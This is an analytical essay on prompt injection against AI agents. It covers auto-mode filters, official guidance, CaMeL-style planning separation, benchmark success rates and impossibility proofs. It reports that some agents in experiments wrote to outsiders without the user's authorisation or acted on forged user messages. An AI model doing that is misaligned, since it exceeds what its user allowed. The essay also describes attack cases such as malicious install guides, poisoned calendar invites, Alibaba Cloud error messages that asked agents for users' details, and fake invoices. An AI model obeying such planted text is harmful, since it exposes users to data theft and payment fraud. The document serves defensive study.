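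The alternative is auto mode, in which software decides whether most actions can go ahead. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. On 14 August it began to make the mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans, so those customers now accept the risk from the remaining 11% by default. Anthropic also cited a commissioned test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation.

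### What users gain

To be useful, an agent has to read documents and do what they require, but this also makes it vulnerable. A coding agent asked to install some software, for example, has to follow the instructions in the software's guide. Willison imagines a guide that tells the reader to first fetch some files with a second program, which steals data. An agent that follows this guide is doing what the programmer asked for. If it refused all instructions from outsiders, it could not install legitimate software either.

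In October 2025 Willison, who understands prompt injection better than most buyers do, spoke of getting "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he was deeply concerned about the risks. Restrictions reduce the benefit because the agent has to stop and wait for a person, who could have spent the time on something else.

Anthropic's staff make the same choice. When Willison asked how they run Claude Code safely, they said almost everyone at the company used auto mode. They have more reason than most people to worry about an accident, but their example is a poor guide for a small business because they know the product's defences well and can get help quickly if something goes wrong.

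OpenClaw gives some idea of the demand for agents outside AI companies. It is a free personal assistant that people connect to their messaging apps, and it has the lethal trifecta by design. Two months after its release, more than 114,000 people had marked it as a favourite on GitHub, although it was awkward to install. That figure is a better measure of interest than of regular use. Cline's 4,000 downloads in eight hours suggest that coding agents have many everyday users, though some of those downloads may have been automated.

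Larger organisations use agents for work largely unrelated to programming. Bunq's assistant lets customers ask about their spending in ordinary language, and companies connect agents to mailboxes to summarise messages and route invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in four other countries, says agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance accepts that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined tasks, but suggests that organisations also consider simplifying or dropping such tasks, which may be safer.

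### Official advice, law and insurance

CISA (2026) and its partners released that guidance on 1 May 2026. The six agencies behind it come from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand). They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In a passage that TinyFish quotes, they also say that until standards mature, organisations should put the ability to contain and reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

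The guidance illustrates the danger with a fictional company that uses an agent for purchasing. To save its staff trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. The agencies call this a confused deputy, Hardy's term for what happened when Tymshare lost its billing file.

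Many organisations will find the advice hard to follow because agents save people the most work in sensitive places, such as a mailbox, a bank account or a company's source code. The agencies' remark about critical infrastructure and defence suggests that many users had already gone beyond low-risk tasks. The guidance also has no legal force. In their 2024 alerts on SQL injection and cross-site scripting, CISA and the FBI could point to a proven fix, and they put most of the responsibility on manufacturers. The agent guidance includes advice for developers and vendors too, but much of it gives the organisations that deploy agents the job of limiting the damage.

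The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers to sell digital products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and most other duties are due to apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

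The Act's implications for prompt injection are less clear. A regulator could treat it as a known exploitable vulnerability, in which case few agents could legally be sold. More probably, manufacturers will have to show that they assessed the risk and limited what an agent can do after a successful injection. Many agents also run mainly on the vendor's servers, and the Act covers online services less fully than products.

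Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. These exclusions apply to much more than prompt injection, and a business may have separate cyber insurance. Still, a company that loses cover for its agents has a stronger reason to restrict them. An exclusion only moves the loss back to the customer, whereas a lower premium for agents without access to payments would encourage companies to adopt that particular safeguard.

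Customers can sometimes get results faster than regulators. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer found Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returning error messages with requests for AI agents to supply the user's login name and internet address, and the agent's own instructions. There is no evidence that any agent did so. The company said it had been trying to identify automated abuse, and it promised to stop within days of the developer's complaint. Alibaba Cloud could stop easily because it had written the messages itself, but the maker of an agent cannot control what strangers write.

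## Defences for agents that resemble the earlier fixes

Developers can limit what an agent does after reading text from strangers, though they can't control the text itself. Some designs choose the agent's actions before it reads anything from outside, much as a parameterised query fixes the database command before adding user input such as a surname. Others restrict the agent's tools or make it ask for approval, like Microsoft's blocks and warnings for attachments and macros. Like virus scanners and staff training, filters and model training only reduce the chance that an attack succeeds.

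### One email task in CaMeL

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL, a design that separates planning from reading. One of those colleagues, Kern, had earlier reported on Google's strict templates for web pages.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains the general approach using the example of an assistant that can use a person's email and calendar. The user tells it to send today's schedule to their boss. An ordinary agent would read the calendar and then decide what to do next. If a stranger had sent the user an invitation containing a prompt injection, the agent might email the schedule to the stranger.

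In CaMeL, a planning model decides what to do before anything reads the calendar. It sees only the user's request and the available tools, and writes a short program that looks roughly like this:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
message = LLM("format this data", schedule)
email.write(message, "john.doe@company.com")
```

Ordinary software, with no language model in it, then carries out the program:

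1. It fetches today's calendar entries and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
2. It passes the entries to a second model, which puts them into a readable form. This quarantined model sees the hostile invitation and may follow it, but it has no tools, so it can only return text.
3. It stores that text without showing it to the planning model.
4. It checks the labels against its rules for sending email. The address came from the plan and not from the calendar, so it sends the message.

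The attacker can't add a step or change the recipient, because the planning model set both at the start. But instructions in the invitation can still change what the quarantined model writes, so John Doe might receive a false schedule or a link to a fake login page.

The labels matter more when outside text has to supply part of the command. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the schedule to whoever wrote about Thursday's meeting. The quarantined model has to find the address in an email, which an attacker may have written. The planning model's program can use the address without the planning model seeing it. Before sending, the software can check the label, which shows that the address came from outside, and refuse to send private data there or ask the user first. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, the word Hardy used for the tokens that would have protected Tymshare's billing file.

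### What the separation costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, with 629 test cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it aims to prevent succeeded. But CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, which raises the running cost, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it. Parameterised queries spread slowly even though they had none of these drawbacks.

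CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. Its designers did not try to prevent harm from misleading text, such as a false summary. They also demonstrated two ways the program's behaviour could leak private information. In one, an attacker causes an error that depends on the private data, so anyone who can see whether the program stopped learns something about the data.

Labels can also fail. FIDES, a similar system, treats data with a missing label as trusted. Office had the same weakness when a document extracted from a container file lost its Mark of the Web.

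The AgentDojo results come from a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knows the defence may do better. In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on the same principle, tested a related system called Progent. They found that it sharply reduced successful attacks, including some adapted to defeat it, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. They tested only one small model and one kind of adapted attack, so this is only modest evidence that such systems would withstand a determined expert.

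### Design patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models. They recommend building agents that do less. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They offer six designs that follow it to different degrees:

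| Pattern | How it works | What an injection in outside content can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside content | Change what those actions contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
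| Dual model | A planning model uses tools, and a quarantined model reads | Change the values the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's original request | Affect any step that still includes the injected text |

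The action selector restricts an agent to a fixed list of actions, much as a website restricts sorting to a fixed list of column names when a query parameter can't protect the sorting command. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password page. This is very safe, but a simple menu could do almost the same job.

Map-reduce would suit a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. If a separate model reads each CV and can return only a score, an instruction hidden in a CV can still get its author a high score, but it can't make the program email the other candidates' CVs to a stranger. The recruiter loses open-ended comparisons between candidates, because no model reads more than one CV.

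Planning ahead works well for email and calendar assistants, since a stranger's message should rarely change which actions the user wants, but it works badly when each step depends on the result of the previous one. An agent that answers questions from a company database often needs to read the first results and correct its query. If it may not read them, it can still run a single query and draw a chart, but it can't check whether the chart answers the question.

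### Lowering an agent's privileges

Under another rule, an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it has just read. After reading an applicant's CV, the recruiter's agent could do only what the applicant could do. It might send a message to the recruiter, but it couldn't open anyone else's application. This addresses the confused deputy problem because the agent has no extra authority for the applicant to exploit.

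Narisetty and colleagues trace the principle to a security model that Biba published in 1977. In that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data loses the right to change more trustworthy data. An agent under this rule can go on reading and summarising, but needs a trusted person's approval before it sends, deletes or pays for anything.

The rule makes an assistant much less useful if it regularly reads email from strangers. A user might ask it to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The sender has no right to change the user's calendar, so the agent would have to ask the user first. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this area, because nobody has a principled way to decide which of them can be made safe.

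Databases could enforce a similar rule for every agent that uses them. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, give the example of a merchant whose description of matcha tea hides an instruction to delete the table of users. Their system marks all data from users and agents as unsafe until it passes a check, and removes any result that draws on unsafe data before the agent sees it. Google's rules for web pages similarly accept only text with a label such as "SafeHtml". In early tests with a different rule, the system barely slowed most queries.

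But the merchant's customers want the agent to read the description, so someone has to decide when ordinary prose is safe. Unlike checking for an angle bracket in a web page, this has no exact test. A check strict enough to stop the attack would also remove many honest descriptions.

### Permissions and restricted modes

Simpler restrictions limit what an agent can do and don't require tracking where each piece of text came from. Some take away almost nothing that users value. If a shop's chatbot can see only the records of the customer who has logged in, it can't reveal another customer's orders, however a request is worded. An agent that writes programs to analyse data can run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that the sandbox in their example didn't make the agent less useful, though an attacker could still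 get data out through the charts and answers the agent produces.

Restricting an agent is harder when its ordinary tools are dangerous. An assistant that tidies a user's files might need only commands to find and move files, but an injection could make it use them to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Outlook's attachment block had a similar limitation with Word documents.

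OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's requests to other websites without needing to recognise an attack. Clever wording should therefore not help an attacker get past it, just as a new subject line didn't help a script file get past Outlook. But the mode protects only users who choose it, as the AutoRun update did while it was an optional download.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user, as Office did with macros for most of 27 years. In theory the agent loses little usefulness, because it can still do anything the user wants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Summers and colleagues add that there are too few qualified people to check everything. The best evidence that they are right is Anthropic's 2026 test, in which most developers approved a clearly dangerous command. That test did not measure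 whether people became less careful over time, so some of the developers may have misunderstood the command rather than grown careless.

The problem is worse for people who aren't programmers, since many of the commands would mean nothing to them. The device also matters, because checking an email before it goes out is easy on a computer screen but much harder when a voice assistant reads it aloud.

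Even a careful user can miss an attack, because a compromised assistant could hide private data in a reply using characters that don't appear on the screen. Companies may also be tempted to skip approval for internal email, which would let an attacker have the agent ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The request would come from someone the colleague knows, as it did for ILOVEYOU's victims.

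A system like CaMeL can at least show users more specific prompts. An ordinary agent might only prompt the user to approve sending a message, while CaMeL's labels could let it prompt the user to approve sending the schedule to an address found in a stranger's email. It could also prompt less often, because it wouldn't need to check an address that the user had supplied. But some of CaMeL's safety still depends on the user's answers, and a system that prompts the user about every message from outside would train people to approve its prompts without reading them too.

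### Filters and training

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts, combines two filters. A probe inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like a hidden instruction. A classifier then checks what the agent is about to do and blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both filters. Anthropic also trains the model to ignore instructions in the content it reads.

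Filters vary greatly in quality. Anthropic tested an early version of its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. Anthropic says the attacker had 100 attempts at each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own. The extension's original filters reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved filters reduced it to 1.4%.

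The usual weakness of filters is that their makers test them against attacks they already know. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues examined twelve published defences, including filters and specially trained models. The original papers gave attack success rates near zero for most of them. Narisetty and colleagues recount that attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and that human testers reached 100%. MySpace's script filter likewise worked until Kamkar studied what it missed.

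### Two Gray Swan tests

The best-known success rates come from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on one of these benchmarks, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Rivals did worse, with rates as high as 92%. These figures probably come from a benchmark for general tool use, though Narisetty and colleagues describe them as coding results. The contents list of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5 puts that benchmark and coding in separate sections.

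Anthropic has since stopped using that benchmark, because its newer models were all scoring close to the maximum. The replacement has 28 scenarios, in which an attacker tries to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Anthropic reports these results in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which it describes a new model's tests:

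| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic's failure rates of 33.6% and 2.0% are not directly comparable, because the two tests use different scenarios and different attacks, and the second allows five more attempts. Some of the difference could come from easier attacks in the second test. No model in the published results here was run on both tests, so one score can't be converted into the other. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, because both models were tested against the same attacks.

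Comparisons between companies also need care. Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the outcome, though it tested its own models without extra filters and its rivals' models as the public gets them, which may include filters. The 1,130 attacks came from a contest, and Anthropic chose ones that worked on several models. It warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is not comparable, because contestants had developed attacks against that model.

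OpenAI's own tests rank its models in the opposite order to the Gray Swan benchmark, on which Luna was more than twice as easy to attack as Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. A company choosing between Sol and Luna would therefore do better to run its own test on the work it plans to give the agent.

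### Results by surface

The same model can be much safer in one kind of work than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through windows and buttons, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with filters. VentureBeat also reports that the previous version, Opus 4.5, had an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a computer-use test. The attacks probably improved between the two tests, since the model is unlikely to have become so much worse.

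Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on three surfaces, meaning the different settings in which an agent works. These are shares of all attempts, with the models set to reason before they act:

| Surface | Scenarios and attempts | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
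| Web browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

Only 0.56% of coding attempts succeeded against the unfiltered model, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. An attacker who kept trying could therefore beat the model in about a third of them. Filters reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios from 13 to four.

In the browser, most of the protection came from the filters. Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of attempts on its own but in none with auto mode, and Opus 4.8's failure rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. Sonnet 5 did best without filters, at 0.93%, although Opus 5 beat it on the Gray Swan benchmark and in computer use.

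The Decoder reported Opus 5's perfect score under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result applies only with auto mode on, according to the article. The test was also fairly small, with 129 scenarios. If attacks succeeded in 1% of such scenarios, a test of that size would still show no successful attacks about a quarter of the time.

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security", and the Gray Swan figure of 2.0% comes from such a set. The attacker in the coding test had learned from earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5. A criminal who spent weeks on the new model might succeed more often than the attackers in either test. But the test attacker could practise on the exact scenarios and try 200 times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks discovery with each attempt.

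### From one attempt to 10,000

On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. If 15 attempts were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.998 multiplied by itself 15 times, or about 97%. The attacker would therefore succeed about 3% of the time, but the reported figure was 2.0%. The same calculation overshoots for other models:

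| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Rounding explains a little of the gap for Opus 5. The true rate for one attempt could be as low as 0.15%, but that would still give 2.2% over 15 attempts.

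The main reason is that the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, so successes cluster. If the first attack works in an easy scenario, the next one probably will too, but a second success there gains the attacker nothing. In a hard scenario, all 15 attempts may fail. In the computer-use test, an extreme example, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If 15 successes had been spread at random over the 14 scenarios, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

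A company can therefore learn more from finding its agent's weakest scenario than from a low average. If the agent is safe in 13 of its 14 jobs but reliably vulnerable in the other, the company can take away its tools for that job or give the work to a person.

A rate of 0.2% also means about 20 successes in 10,000 attacks, assuming the attacks are all different and of the same quality as those in the benchmark. If a criminal sent one message to 10,000 agents running on the same model, the results would be more uneven. Most such messages would fail against every agent, but one that worked might work hundreds or thousands of times. Anthropic similarly points out that a hidden instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it.

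Whether 20 successful attacks are tolerable depends on the agent's tools. Twenty misleading summaries might do little harm, but 20 payments of $88,000, the amount on the fake invoices of October 2026, would total $1.76 million. Filters should reduce the number of successful attacks, but the criminal can send another 10,000 messages for very little money.

Amateurs seem to do much worse than the benchmark's attackers. In one public challenge, all of about 6,000 attempts to hijack an agent failed, whereas a success rate of 0.2% would have produced about 12 successes. Many people probably tried the same few ideas, while the benchmark contained only attacks that had already worked on several models. Someone with a reliable attack might also have preferred to keep it secret. The challenge is good evidence that casual attackers now have little chance against a well-defended agent, but weak evidence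 about experts.

### Newer models and pasted text

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that companies are getting much better at blocking particular cases. The models released since then are consistent with both claims.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. This matters because companies are likely to use cheap models for jobs such as sorting email, where an agent reads a lot of text from strangers.

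Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, says that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt injection test it reports, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The weakness must therefore lie outside what those tests covered. One possibility is text that users paste into their own messages, which Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists among the subjects on which developers may need to adjust their instructions.

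People often paste an email or part of a web page into a chat and ask for help with it. If the pasted text contains a prompt injection, the injection reaches the model as part of the user's request. Separation by design doesn't solve this, because CaMeL and similar systems treat whatever the user types or pastes as trusted, so the planning model would read the attacker's instruction before writing its program.

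## Where the comparison with earlier attacks holds and where it fails

In an early post about attacks on GPT-3, Willison said he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". Developers have since built much better defences, but they still disagree about whether prompt injection can have a complete fix like the parameterised query. The other lessons from earlier attacks apply only in part.

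### Separating data from instructions

A database handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can guarantee that a value never runs as a command. Some ARM processors do something similar by tagging areas of memory with their purpose. David C argues that a language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training, markers and detectors are attempts to add one. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler needed only an access token for the right file, but nothing similar will stop a stranger's text from influencing a model.

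One reply is that developers can put the boundary around the model. In CaMeL, ordinary software carries out a plan that the model wrote before it saw any outside text. David C recommends such designs, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a fix. AT&T ended the blue box without making its voice circuits able to distinguish a whistle from a signalling tone. By the same standard, CaMeL fixes attacks in which a stranger's text adds a step to the plan, but not those that falsify a summary, because the model has to read the stranger's text to summarise it.

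Other researchers are trying to build the boundary into the model. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the same word normally gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so the word "send" in an email enters the model in a different form from "send" in the developer's instructions. An attacker can't fake the difference by typing a marker, because the program around the model selects which tokens to rotate.

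Zverev and colleagues made this change, called ASIDE, to several small models and trained them on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. On average, the success rate of hidden instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% in one test and from 45% to 36% in another. The models stayed about as useful as before. ASIDE is at least a partial counterexample to Schneier and Barath Raghavan's claim that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

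But a model still has to learn what the rotation means, and it sometimes follows instructions in the data anyway. A database can't execute a parameter as a command. ASIDE also requires the application to identify in advance which text is data. An email program can do this, but a chatbot can't identify which part of a message the user pasted from somewhere else.

### What the impossibility results prove

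In July 2026, Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case" and linked to a paper. A reader objected that the paper was about jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get past a model's rules, and that a different kind of model might avoid the problem. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) fits the reader's description, but so would other papers.

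Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument goes like this:

1. Treat a system's guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof.
2. Consider the statement that no program of a given length or shorter can print a particular forbidden prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many short programs, so the statement is true of some prompts.
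3. Suppose the checker could verify this for some prompt. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and print it.
4. If the given length is large enough, the search program is shorter than that. It has therefore printed a prompt that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction.

So the checker can never verify some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any guardrails, and NIST announced the result in those terms in June 2026.

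This proof alone doesn't establish that conclusion. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of a program, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would also make the system useless. The conclusion is still very plausible because people can phrase the same request in endless ways, but the long record of broken filters supports it better.

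*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) does take usefulness into account. It considers a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Ideally the program would leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every result safe, but the paper proves that no program can do all three. On a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the program changes nothing up to the edge of the safe region. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt on the edge unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly safe.

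A computer has checked this proof, so it is correct for the programs it covers, but it doesn't cover training, filters that reject a prompt outright, checks on a model's output or human review. Companies mostly rely on those defences, so the result has little bearing on systems such as Anthropic's auto mode, which blocks actions.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) contains the proof closest to David C's argument. The proof limits how accurately any detector can tell, from the numbers inside a model, whether a piece of text came from the developer or an outsider. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − D), where D measures how different the two sets of numbers are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With D at 0.98, the best possible detector would be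 wrong 1% of the time.

Developers and attackers both use words like "the", so the overlap is certain for single words. Deeper in the model, where the numbers also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. They also exclude models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which software outside the model authorises each action. Their result is that security can't be guaranteed. A single failure in a billion attempts would break such a guarantee, so the result can't predict how often attacks will succeed.

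These results are good reasons not to expect a perfect filter or a perfectly trained model. OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. But none of the proofs rules out a safe payment system in which ordinary software checks every transfer against rules the model can't change. Schneier's claim is therefore stronger for a general-purpose assistant than for an agent with one narrow job.

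### Work that depends on other people's text

When Microsoft blocked macros from the internet, most people did not lose any features they used. But people often want an agent because it can act on what others have written. Schneier observed in 2024 that the influence of data on a model's behaviour is one of its most powerful features and also makes prompt injection possible.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, so a filter that looks for one won't help. The approval may be false, in which case an agent that acts on it will pay a fraudster. Ignoring all such claims would prevent this, but the agent would then turn away honest employees too.

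They also prove that an agent can't avoid this trade-off when an honest request and a forged one look identical even after it has checked everything it can. The agent must be equally likely to pay either one. If it pays 90% of honest requests, it also pays 90% of forged ones, and reducing that to 10% means refusing 90% of the honest requests. Further training can't help, because the agent doesn't have the information to tell them apart.

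The proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur. An agent could look up the approval in the company's expenses system, check a digital signature or ask the head of department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent. That is a serious problem for an assistant that handles a whole inbox, but a refund agent may need to verify only one or two kinds of claim.

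Cruder restrictions also have drawbacks. Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's protection against harmful websites, considers several in text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*. A list of known bad sites is always out of date and is unlikely to include a site that attacks only agents. A list of good sites doesn't work either, because reputable sites carry comments and adverts from strangers. An agent with no access to the user's data or accounts can do little harm, but it also can't book a restaurant, order flowers or send a calendar reminder.

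Cross-site scripting is a closer precedent than macros in one respect, because website operators also wanted to keep some of what strangers sent them. But a sanitiser can keep bold type and remove scripts because their markup is different, whereas an honest refund request and a fraudulent one can be identical word for word.

### Refusals and retries

A model can recognise a hostile instruction, refuse it and warn the user, which no earlier system in this history could do. A macro, for example, runs whenever Office allows it. Some models did refuse and warn the user when Sublime Security tested the fake invoices of October 2026. Willison suggested early on that defences that were 95% effective might be good enough for some applications.

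The macro block showed that a defense can contain attacks without stopping all of them. For AI systems, Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. A low success rate could therefore count as containment if it made attacks unprofitable.

Suppose a criminal emails invoices for $88,000 at a cost of one cent each, and 0.2% of the agents that receive them pay. Each email then earns $176 on average. To make the emails unprofitable by improving only the model, developers would have to reduce the success rate to about one in nine million. If agents could pay no more than $5 without a person's approval, a 0.2% success rate would just cover the cost of the emails. Real criminals have other costs, such as moving the stolen money, so the true thresholds are less extreme. But a limit on payments could still do more than any likely improvement in the model.

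The success rate can also rise steeply when an attacker learns from failures. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Ordinary emails claiming that the assistant had permission to reply worked in 0.67% of cases. When a second model wrote the emails and revised them after each failure, with up to 15 tries in each of three runs, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. It usually did this by forging an earlier message from the user. The assistant labelled one of the original emails a prompt injection, but treated the forged message in a later version as the user's own instruction.

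The attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and received detailed feedback after each attempt, advantages that a criminal might not have. But criminals can often buy the same product and practise on their own account. David C recommends logging failed tool requests, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failures can give an early warning. These logs won't reveal an attacker who has practised elsewhere.

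Commercial defences have the same weakness. In August 2026, Anthropic cited a perfect test result for auto mode. A month later, Willison (2026) reported an attack found by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who estimated that it worked 80% of the time.

An attacker needs only one reliable method, so a low failure rate in a benchmark doesn't mean that attacks are contained. A low rate comes closer to containment if the agent can't do much damage and failed attempts are likely to expose the attacker.

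### Central updates and local permissions

SQL injection lasted partly because hundreds of thousands of website owners had to repair their own code. But a few AI companies can improve the model or its filters for most of their customers at once, much as Microsoft did with its AutoRun update. Customers who moved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, for example, did not have to rebuild their agents to get a model that was harder to attack.

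The same concentration helps attackers, because a message that works on one agent may work on every agent that uses the same model. It may also work on other companies' models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to assistants running on other models. The emails succeeded in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

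A better model also can't decide what a particular customer's agent should be allowed to do. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email contained two requests. The user had authorised the first, such as updating a project tracker, but not the second, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. There was no attacker. The table shows how often each model wrote to the outsider:

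| Model | User's original instructions | With a rule that outside messages need approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

The newer GPT model did better than the older one, but adding one rule from the user made a bigger difference than changing models. An AI company can't write that rule for everyone, because a sales team may want its agent to email outsiders. Some of the work of securing agents will therefore remain with thousands of customers, as it did with SQL injection.

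AI companies may also be slow to restrict agents even where they could. Lawrence compares them to countries in an arms race, with each company afraid that a less cautious rival will win the market by offering a more powerful agent. Anderson gives a similar explanation for why vendors ship first and fix security later.

### Four years and three months after the first description

In December 2026, prompt injection is four years and three months past its first public description. The earlier classes of attack were in very different positions at the same age:

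| Class | Date at the same age | Harm so far | Defences so far | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | March 2003 | Thefts from individual sites, such as Guess | Parameterised queries, but not yet in MySQL | Mass attacks almost five years later |
| Cross-site scripting | May 2004 | No mass attack | Escaping, if programmers remembered it | The Samy worm 17 months later |
| Office macros | December 1999 | Melissa, which disrupted about a million email accounts | Warnings, signatures and a strict optional setting | A lasting default block after more than 22 years |
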